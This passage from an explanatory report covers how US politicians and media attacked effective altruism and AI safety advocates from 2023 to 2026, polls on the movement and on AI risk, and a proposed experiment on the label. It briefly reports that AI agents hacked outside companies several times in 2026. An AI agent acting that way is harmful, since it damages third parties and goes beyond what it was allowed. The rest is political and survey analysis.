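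People expect impartial altruists to make worse partners, but they may be too pessimistic. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues found no such problem when they studied the partners. But the altruists in question were organ donors, who are warmer than average. Effective altruists put less weight on family loyalty, so their partners might answer differently.

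In seven studies with 1,690 participants, *Charity or Solidarity?* (Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues, 2026) described donors who gave identical amounts out of either generosity or justice. Observers thought less of donors who announced their own motives than of donors whose motives the experimenters described. The penalty was larger for donors who claimed to be generous, whom observers suspected of trying to improve their reputations. A public pledge to give away a tenth of your income is this sort of announcement, and many effective altruists make one because they hope others will copy them.

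Do-gooders of any kind, presumably including vegetarians and climate campaigners, would face some of the same hostility. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of research on the social costs of helping, notes that people often hold negative stereotypes of socially conscious individuals.

### From distrust to motive claims

Critics who distrust effective altruists may be reacting to how members reason. These experiments held the good deed constant and changed the reasoning style or the choice behind it, which was enough to produce distrust. A sincere member who talks about cost per life saved would provoke the same reaction, so it is weak evidence of insincerity.

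People can also distrust someone without thinking she is selfish. When Everett and colleagues asked their first group of participants about motives, the participants rated the character who chose strangers as much more strategic than the one who chose family (4.81 out of 7 compared with 3.18), but almost exactly as altruistic (5.49 compared with 5.53). A critic who concludes that she must want something for herself because she calculates is going further than these participants did.

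Defenders of the movement can also misuse this research. Dismissing a critic because people are prone to suspect calculating donors would be another genetic fallacy, since a particular suspicion can still be correct, as it would have been of Bankman-Fried, a calculating donor who stole.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to AI safety. The participants were mostly Americans answering questions online about hypothetical people, and the experiments covered donors, volunteers and trolley dilemmas, but not warnings about a technology. AE Studio's questionnaires did cover alignment researchers, but measured only the researchers' own traits. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone isn't asking listeners to put strangers ahead of their children, since the children are in danger too, so the penalty for impartiality may be small. It also may not matter much for policy, because participants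 thought that a person who favoured strangers would make at least as good a political leader. Yudkowsky's remark about how many people could acceptably die to prevent AGI is much closer to the trolley dilemmas, where participants rated speakers who were willing to sacrifice people lower on every measure, including fitness to lead.

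## How politicians and the press turned the criticism on AI safety advocates

American politicians paid little attention to effective altruism when its members were mostly buying malaria nets. They took an interest once people connected with the movement sat on an AI company's board, worked in Senate offices and backed bills to regulate the industry. Since 2023 opponents have blamed the movement for the sacking of a chief executive, a network of congressional staff, a Californian bill, a failed military contract and a national panic about AI, although these disputes had little in common except AI and the movement's name.

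### 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman got his job back within five days. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'".

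The ties to effective altruism were real, but later accounts don't identify the movement's ideas as the cause of Altman's firing. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner, too, complained mainly that he had withheld information from the board. The episode still gave investors an example of what effective altruists might do with power over an AI company.

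Politico had already given Washington a different reason for suspicion in October 2023, when it published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first class of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, relied on most for AI legislation. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI.

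Critics told Politico that licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals, and that Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest in Horizon fellows working on laws in which their funder had a stake. Horizon answered that it pursued no particular policies and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Yet in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed people with other views. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer includes this wording.

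Jeff Alstott, an effective altruist at the RAND Corporation, emailed a licensing plan to several people at a network of policy groups. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, explained that the plan wasn't final.

Politico documented the funding well but had weaker evidence of a scheme to enrich AI companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". An Open Philanthropy spokesperson argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, though many experts disputed this. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows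 came from, which would be worthwhile whatever anyone's motives were.

In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon shifted his focus from the movement's funding to its members. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley* he described effective altruists in Washington as "usually white, typically male" and often from privileged backgrounds. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a cult and said she used to describe its members as white, male, vegan marathon runners. She also thought she could recognise them because they went by three initials, as Sam Bankman-Fried did, though people outside the movement do this too.

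Connell made a more serious complaint about a Johns Hopkins University centre where she had recently worked, saying that her superiors pressed researchers to present problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats began long before 2016, when it received its first grant from the funder. Other researchers would criticise the movement only anonymously, because they feared losing their funding. This fear is a reason for concern, and Cremer had described it two years earlier.

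In the 2024 fight over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, opponents criticized the bill's backers as well as the bill. They pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tested AI systems and might have gained customers from the law. Hendrycks said he would give up his shares. But some of the bill's most powerful opponents were Democrats who objected to the bill itself. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

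### November 2025 to May 2026

David Sacks's theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI, and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, above all Dustin Moskovitz. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how Sacks concluded that this "propaganda money" had taught Americans to distrust AI. Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

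Moskovitz's funding is only one of many differences between China and the United States. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which gives the same figures for those two countries, puts Canada at 40 per cent and the Netherlands at 36, so the Dutch figure would need a different explanation. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the message the donors paid for doesn't explain most people's worries.

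In February 2026 the movement's name came up in a dispute over military use of AI that had little to do with extinction. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had asked for two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth had been promising for weeks that the department's AI would not be "woke". Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*, reported that the company had until Friday to give way or lose $200 million.

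Anthropic held out, and on Friday, 27 February, Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to seize a veto over military operations. He mocked its "defective altruism" and ordered his department to label the company a supply-chain risk. Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's tools across the government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Pentagon's top research and technology official called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a God-complex".

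Hegseth had a point about control, since any condition on how soldiers may use a product gives its maker some say over what they do. But bringing up effective altruism added nothing to his case. Many people with no interest in the movement object to mass surveillance, and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, called both exceptions "commonsense policies" in his *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). In *Department of War*, a thread on the movement's forum that reproduces Hegseth's post, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic didn't oppose autonomous weapons on principle, but thought the technology wasn't reliable yet.

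Conservative newspapers took up the subject in May. The New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026) accused the movement of planting over 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms to spread its philosophy. The Post complained that one of them, New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, used his column to solicit donations. The word "embedded" implies that someone secretly placed Klein at the Times, but he recommended charities openly. The Post also described the movement as progressive and, in the next sentence, as distrustful of government welfare. A defender of the movement argued in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that nearly every sentence of the story was wrong.

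That month, Trump's own supporters also came under suspicion. Amy Kremer, who has promoted Trump for years, leads Humans First, a group that had released a letter calling for careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raises the possibility that she is the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists launched. The word "unwitting" makes the charge almost impossible to rebut, because it could be true even if Kremer believes every line of the letter.

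The sums in these stories also grew. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes the New York Post's account of a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. According to the report, "doomer" donors had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. They had supposedly given $611 million to candidates, 99.8 per cent of them Democrats, and to "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. The blogger calls this deceptive, with good reason. The percentage covers only the candidates, so it doesn't show how much of the $611 million went to Democrats. The $5.9 billion is several times what Weiss-Blatt had traced to AI risk, so it probably includes gifts to other causes, such as malaria nets.

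### September 2026

Leaders of AI companies set off the September campaign. After AI agents hacked outside companies several times, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all called for slower development. As a group, they did not fit the label "effective altruist" well. Directors with ties to the movement had voted to fire Altman three years earlier, and Musk, who once called effective altruism a "close match" to his philosophy, had spent heavily to elect Trump.

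Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", timed for the midterm elections and aimed partly at open-source AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump followed on Monday 14 September with a barrage of posts. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", grouped them with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference run by the podcast, and told the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

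Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. One possible answer is that they are frightened. In 2023, critics quoted by Politico had suspected that the big companies wanted rules because the rules would protect them, but the same rule could hardly both protect and cripple a company.

Trump's own officials had treated some dangers from AI as real. Anthropic had given about 50 companies early access to its Mythos model and wanted to extend it to 120. The White House objected because the model was so good at creating ways to break into software, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump's phrase "whole thing" doesn't distinguish between hacking and a robot takeover, though someone can worry about the first and laugh at the second.

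Sankar's essay comparing effective altruists to Leninists also came out that Monday. By Tuesday afternoon the Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Both statements appeared on one account, DoWCTO, which Scribner links to. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) describes a "chorus" of officials and includes Hegseth's phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" without a date. Hegseth wrote those words in February, about surveillance and weapons, so the Pentagon's part in the September chorus was smaller than the article makes it appear.

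On 16 September, Sacks suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped to start the alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Like Goertzel's milder version of the charge, this is at most evidence of planning, not of a hoax. The next day, Semafor reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy (Gold 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*).

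Effective altruists often side with the hawks on the race with China, the administration's main policy concern. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which is otherwise suspicious of the Horizon fellows, acknowledges that effective altruists and China hawks both tend to support export controls to limit China's military use of AI. An official who cared mainly about beating China would have reason to treat effective altruists as allies on that issue.

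### The memo

A memo attacking the movement began to circulate inside the White House in the week of 21 September. Axios obtained a copy, and *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump wrote it with him in mind. The adviser doesn't work for the White House, so the AFP article that eNCA carried in November makes the memo sound more official than it was by calling it "a White House memo".

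The adviser portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built its network. A passage on "The Anthropic knot" covers his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without connecting any of them to Amodei, and mentioned Bankman-Fried.

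The pipeline exists, and Coefficient Giving boasts that it paid for it. The adviser was less accurate about members' values, accusing them of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, future people before living ones and possible machine minds before Americans. Most members would say that a foreigner counts the same as a citizen, and that a dollar does more good in a poorer country. Similarly, the case for helping shrimp is that they are numerous and cheap to help, and someone can accept it without thinking that a shrimp matters as much as a child.

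The line about future people describes longtermists more fairly. But it has little to do with AI if the danger is as close as Coxon thinks, because the families the adviser wanted to protect would themselves be at risk.

Amodei's usefulness as a target may have mattered more than any of this. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. A senior official said White House staff had advised against a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Nolan and Forlini go further and describe the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. This is also a claim about motives, and anonymous remarks about a foil are decent but not conclusive evidence for it.

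Dislike of the movement extended beyond Trump's allies. One Democratic donor told Axios that the members' beliefs were crazy and dangerous and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit". This was only the donor's opinion, and the donor was a technology entrepreneur with money in an AI company.

### Which members the critics described

Progressive critics had described effective altruism as a club of privileged white men, while conservative critics described its members as left-wing vegans with strange ideas about gender. Nolan and Forlini took figures for both descriptions from the 2024 EA Survey, which supports the core of each, since most respondents were white, most were men and 70 per cent leaned left.

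The evidence for the other details is thinner. The description of members as "privileged" is based mainly on which universities they attended. Connell gave no count of vegans, although a movement that campaigns against factory farming surely has a higher proportion of them than the general population. Some members support open borders or think that gender is a social construct. Opponents used this in inflammatory social media posts, which can't show how common those views are. Members' low scores for traditionalism in AE Studio's survey make liberal views on gender likely, but women at the movement's London meetings had complained about anti-feminist views.

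Many of the people who complained to Politico for its story about the Horizon fellows were worried about racial bias and corporate power. When the Daily Caller News Foundation summarised the story, it described the funder as "left-wing", and Townhall's *The Left’s Cult of 'Effective Altruism' Will Doom America's AI Future* makes the same accusation in its title. The same fellows and grants could therefore alarm readers with opposite politics.

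Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, made the progressive argument carefully. He told Politico that technology was "not an area that often selects for diversity", and that AI was already deciding whose résumé an employer would read. He was also concerned about existential risk, but thought the present harms were more immediate. Representative Ted Lieu believed that people who warned of catastrophe were sincere, but noticed that very few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. This is better evidence of advocates' blind spots than their race is, because legislators can see directly what advocates ask for, and those requests are more closely related to what they overlook.

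Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, replied that Congress could deal with both kinds of risk. He then gave Lieu's point some support by dismissing the concern about facial recognition as a "major distraction" based on "cherry-picked examples".

The survey figures don't describe Altman, Musk or Hassabis, who helped raise the alarm in September. The coverage reported that effective altruists are 32 years old on average and mostly vote for the left, but neither fact is evidence about whether AI agents had hacked anybody.

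### Anthropic's denials and the dropped label

Anthropic's leaders responded to such attacks by denying, as they had for some time, that they belonged to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has denied in press interviews that he is a member.

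All of this can be true if being a member means calling yourself an effective altruist, which is the EA Survey's test, but it is not candid about the company's history. In 2023 one of Anthropic's four directors was Luke Muehlhauser, who handled AI policy for Open Philanthropy. In September of that year Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a prominent effective altruist, joined the trust that helps to oversee the company. Karnofsky is Dario Amodei's former roommate and his brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny "financially disinterested", so these ties are poor evidence of greed, but they are good evidence that the movement was more than a set of terms.

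Anthropic could answer more fully by setting out these ties itself and explaining why its founders still don't consider themselves members. Critics would still object, but they couldn't present each old connection as a discovery. The denials didn't protect Amodei, since the memo still put him at the centre of the movement.

Others have moved away from the label for different reasons. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of engineered systems at Delft University of Technology, told Politico in 2023 that he no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now". Dobbe isn't an effective altruist, and he blamed the movement for taking over the field. So the criticism also affects researchers who share some of the critics' concerns, if they have to rename their existing work.

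Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in the same month that Sacks accused it of buying propaganda. The change was probably not an attempt to escape the criticism, since the old name never mentioned effective altruism and large organisations rarely rename themselves in a few days. Dropping a label can also look like concealment, a suspicion Kremer faced despite never having used the effective altruism label.

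### The movement's answer

By November 2026 the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP he saw the attention as a chance to open up, because people were now curious. He said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that members could do a better job of explaining how they approach hard questions. He thought the movement was recovering after some difficult years, and cited attendance at its New York conference in October.

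A movement without a leader has a harder time explaining itself. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks the lack of a leader is good but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Members do interpret the same values differently, as Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit and attended the conference, said, and that is hard to convey in a meme. Wijesinghe said members should embrace the differences.

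Robinson's plan should help with people who misunderstand effective altruism. It can do less about people who understand impartial concern and reject it, as the memo's author seems to. Someone who believes a government or donor owes far more to compatriots than to foreigners disagrees with effective altruists, and explaining effective altruism more clearly might only sharpen that disagreement.

Members had argued about this on their forum after Hegseth's post in February. One commenter warned that the movement had a public relations problem with half the American political spectrum and was making it worse by "virtue signaling". Others replied that pandering to Trump's supporters would be dangerous and probably futile, and one said they had never been prouder to be an effective altruist. The first commenter conceded that some of the differences were almost unbridgeable, but didn't think making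 AI safe had to be one of them. Kremer's letter, three months later, suggests the commenter was right about AI safety.

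## Opinion polls on effective altruism and AI risk

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent of the population really knew what the term "effective altruism" meant. The forum commenter who worried about alienating half the American political spectrum was assuming that most of those people had heard of it.

### How many people know the term

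About 12 per cent of Americans would claim to have heard of effective altruism. To check such claims, Rethink Priorities included an invented term, "globally neutral advocacy", in its list, and 8 per cent said they had heard of that too. Only 5 per cent said they had heard of "longtermism". Many people seem to tick a phrase because they recognise the words in it.

Anyone who picked effective altruism then had to say whether they had at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it. The researchers applied two tests to these explanations. The loose test required an allusion to some of the movement's core ideas. The strict test required an unmistakable reference, for example to doing as much good as possible through charity or careers, or to a person or scandal associated with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count.

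Polls that skip these steps report much higher familiarity. In 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with effective altruism, and 22 per cent said yes. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a reply on the movement's forum, calls that result "exceptionally unlikely to be true" and compares it with surveys that checked whether respondents really knew the term. *Pulse 2024* reports the first wave of the series that continued in 2025.

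| Survey | Claimed to know the term | Passed a loose test | Passed a strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 6,130 people | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| YouGov, 2023 | 22% | no test | no test |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

Men were two to three times as likely as women to have heard of effective altruism, and awareness was higher among richer and more educated people. Only about 1 to 2 per cent of respondents said they had heard of MacAskill or Bostrom, two of the movement's thinkers, which was similar to the share for a made-up name. By comparison, 20 per cent had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried and 62 per cent of OpenAI. Most Americans who heard the warnings of September 2026 therefore probably heard them from the heads of AI companies, without connecting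 them to effective altruism.

### Whether people who know the movement like it

Singer writes that the movement "enjoys majority support among those who are familiar with its tenets", and cites "How effective altruism conquered the world", an article The Economist published on 1 October 2026. His post doesn't give a percentage, a survey question or a sample size. The phrase "familiar with its tenets" could describe either the few people who already knew about the movement or everyone who has just read a pollster's description of it.

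Rethink Priorities surveyed both groups in 2025 and found that a majority of each felt positive about effective altruism. Among people who passed one of its tests, 65 to 70 per cent felt at least slightly positive and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. Among people who had never heard of effective altruism before reading a short description, 57 per cent were positive, 36 per cent neutral and 7 per cent negative. Singer's claim was therefore probably true in either sense in 2025.

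The first majority is uncertain, though, because it comes from so few people. One to two per cent of 5,600 is 56 to 112 people, and a result of 67 per cent from 80 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. In the 2024 wave, only 51 per cent of people who passed the strict test were positive, and 38 per cent were negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the two waves, but samples this small could reveal only a large change.

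The second majority depends on the description people were given, which presented effective altruists as looking for "the most effective ways of doing good" and mentioned AI only at the end, as an example of a long-term risk. Few people would object to that. A description that began with FTX or shrimp welfare would surely get a different answer. People who knew of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4 by the strict test, compared with 5.6 from those who didn't.

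YouGov's 2023 poll also found approval, with 81 per cent of those who claimed to know the movement in favour of it. But if 3 per cent of Americans knew the term and 22 per cent claimed to, only about one in seven of those who claimed to know it actually did. Even if all of those who knew it had disapproved, approval from 94 per cent of the rest would have been enough to produce the 81 per cent figure. The result is therefore almost no evidence of what people who know the movement think of it. The majority that Singer cites is open to the same objection unless the pollster tested people's knowledge.

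Singer also contrasts the movement's majority with President Trump's net approval of −26, but the two figures aren't comparable. Nearly every American has an opinion of Trump, while only a tiny and unusual group knows about effective altruism.

Both of Rethink Priorities' survey waves ended before Sacks accused the movement's donors of buying propaganda and before Hegseth mocked "defective altruism", so they provide a baseline but can't show how the attacks affected opinion. In 2025, half of Republicans who read a description of effective altruism liked the idea and 10 per cent disliked it, compared with 67 and 4 per cent of Democrats. With so few Republicans opposed, the administration could still turn many of its supporters against effective altruism. Sentiment had already fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

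### Worry about AI before September 2026

Many Americans were worried about AI long before the Trump administration took up the subject. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, and the figures were 18 and 25 per cent.

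This wording is ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone else who gives the same odds might say "not very" because the chance is small. The answers are useful for tracking changes in concern over time, but they don't measure how likely people think extinction is.

In a survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered the latest figure in July, two months before the campaign, and noted that it was nearly half among adults under 30. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, by McClain and Park (2026) of the Pew Research Center, reported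 that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and emphasised young adults' fear of losing jobs.

Seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs in the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and nearly eight in ten did in Gallup's survey. These results support Matthew Adelstein's point that most people worry about things the movement's donors rarely talk about.

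Hegseth posted a criticism of Anthropic on 27 February 2026 that also attacked effective altruism, and YouGov polled Americans from 6 to 9 March. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports that limits on the military's use of AI tools, which Hegseth had attacked, still had more supporters than opponents. The poll can't show whether he changed any minds, since support may have been higher before his post.

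### The September polls

On 23 September, Nolan and Forlini wrote that opposition to AI "seems to have *grown*" since the administration began its campaign. Their evidence was a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

The poll can't support that conclusion. Trump began his series of posts on Monday 14 September, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) was online by the morning of Wednesday 16 September, so Politico's pollsters must have finished their interviews within about two days of his first posts, if not before them. A single poll also can't show growth without an earlier answer to the same question. And the headline's word "fear" goes beyond the result, because a person can call a risk moderate without fearing it.

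The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) instead set the result in the context of recent warnings from industry figures. Those warnings are at least as plausible an explanation for the worry, since people had just heard the heads of the biggest AI companies call for slower development.

Later polls also found widespread concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September under the same title as its March poll, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*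 (2026) reported a poll from that autumn in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Apparent trends in these polls may reflect differences between pollsters and questions rather than changes in opinion. Concern about human survival appeared to rise from 63 to 73 per cent in two weeks, which could suggest that the campaign backfired, but the two figures come from different pollsters who asked different questions. It is easier to say one is "concerned" about a threat than to rate the risk as moderate, so the wording could account for the entire ten-point rise. The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast was 71 per cent in May, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), and 64 per cent in October, in an AP-NORC poll covered by Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing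 too fast* (2026). This could suggest that the campaign worked, but these figures also come from different pollsters.

### Why rising worry doesn't show that the attacks failed

Suppose worry did rise during the campaign, as it may well have done. The change that pollsters observe has two parts:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{effect of the attacks} + \text{effect of everything else}$$

The polls can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the many other events around then, including the AI agents' hacks, the chief executives' warnings and Jacob Coxon's resignation. If concern rose by 10 points but would have risen by 15 without the attacks, then the attacks reduced it by 5. If it would have risen by only 5 without them, the attacks backfired and added 5 points.

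To tell which case is real, a researcher would need a comparison group that lived through the same events but not the attacks. Britain comes closest. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also rose there after a week of warnings about AI, which suggests that worry can rise without a presidential campaign against effective altruism. If polls asked the same question in both countries before and after the attacks, a researcher could subtract the British change from the American one and attribute the difference to the attacks. But Britons also read about Trump's posts, and Americans may react more strongly to news about American companies. The estimate would be rough, though better than one based on American polls alone.

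Another approach is to compare Trump's likely supporters with everyone else. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that on 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

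This is the pattern I'd expect an observer to cite if the attacks had kept conservatives calm while events alarmed everyone else.

The gap also has more ordinary explanations. The comparison covers three years, so most of the gap may have opened before September 2026. Liberals may also have grown more alarmed because a president they distrust now sets AI policy. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that any technology, not only AI, might end the human race. Some of the gap therefore has nothing to do with AI or effective altruism.

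None of these questions was about the people giving the warnings. A voter might be as afraid of AI as before but have decided that AI safety advocates are cranks. The attacks would then have damaged the advocates' reputation, and a poll about extinction would not show it.

### Women and worry about AI

Among the public, women are more worried about AI than men are, so a critic would be wrong to conclude from the male majority in AI safety that mostly men worry about AI.

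*The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025) describes a survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Thirty-six per cent of men thought AI would improve the state's economy, compared with 18 per cent of women. Men were also more likely to think AI would help them as informed voters (41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of women), and about twice as likely to support the government's use of AI in decisions about them or their community. Differences by political party were relatively small. Women chose "don't know" more often on nearly all the questions about work and the economy, so their lower optimism partly reflects uncertainty rather than fear.

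George and Manalese also cite a 2025 Pew study as showing that women were twice as likely as men to be concerned about AI rather than excited. If about half of all adults feel that way, this ratio would mean roughly two-thirds of women and one-third of men. The size of the gender gap is less certain than its direction, because other evidence suggests a smaller gap. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, found that being a woman predicted concern about AI only modestly, and that its statistical model explained just 8 per cent of the variation between people.

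Part of the gap may come from differences in experience with AI. Women adopt generative AI at a 25 per cent lower rate than men, according to research that George and Manalese cite. In YouGov's March poll, 62 per cent of people who had seen AI used but had never used it expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47 per cent of all respondents. But people who dislike AI also have less reason to try it, so inexperience could be either a cause or a result of negative views.

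These results refute the claim that only men worry about AI. Men could still worry more than women about extinction in particular, since the Californian questions were about the economy, voting and government. George and Manalese suggest that women may be concerned about biased hiring systems, sexual deepfakes and the automation of jobs that women tend to hold. Many AI safety researchers don't work on any of these problems.

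Women's greater worry about AI is therefore evidence against the criticism that AI safety researchers are indulging a fear that women find silly. But if men do most of the research, the gender gap also strengthens the case for asking whether the field has picked the dangers that worried people care about. Representative Lieu's complaint about facial recognition was an example of this criticism. Effective altruism also seems to be missing potential supporters, since women liked Rethink Priorities' description of it more than the population as a whole did, but were much less likely to have heard of it.

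### An experiment on the label

Adding the words "effective altruist" to only some copies of a warning would directly test whether they discredit it. *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more*, a page on a forecasting site, describes a related British pilot study in which about 1,200 people rated how much they liked various causes and terms on a seven-point scale. But someone can dislike a term and still believe a person associated with it, so testing the term's effect on credibility requires showing people an actual message.

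Everyone would read the same short warning from an AI researcher who wants the government to require safety tests. A computer would assign each reader at random to one of four versions:

1. The researcher has no stated affiliation.
2. The researcher is "an effective altruist", with no explanation.
3. The researcher is an effective altruist, and a sentence describes the movement as its members would.
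4. The researcher is an effective altruist, and a sentence describes the movement as the White House adviser's memo did.

Readers would then say whether they supported the tests, how dangerous they thought AI was, and whether they thought the researcher was sincere. These questions should be separate because the label might make people doubt the researcher without changing their minds about the law. Random assignment would solve the problem that the September polls can't, since all four groups would have seen the same news.

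The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose about half of readers support the tests, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each group then needs

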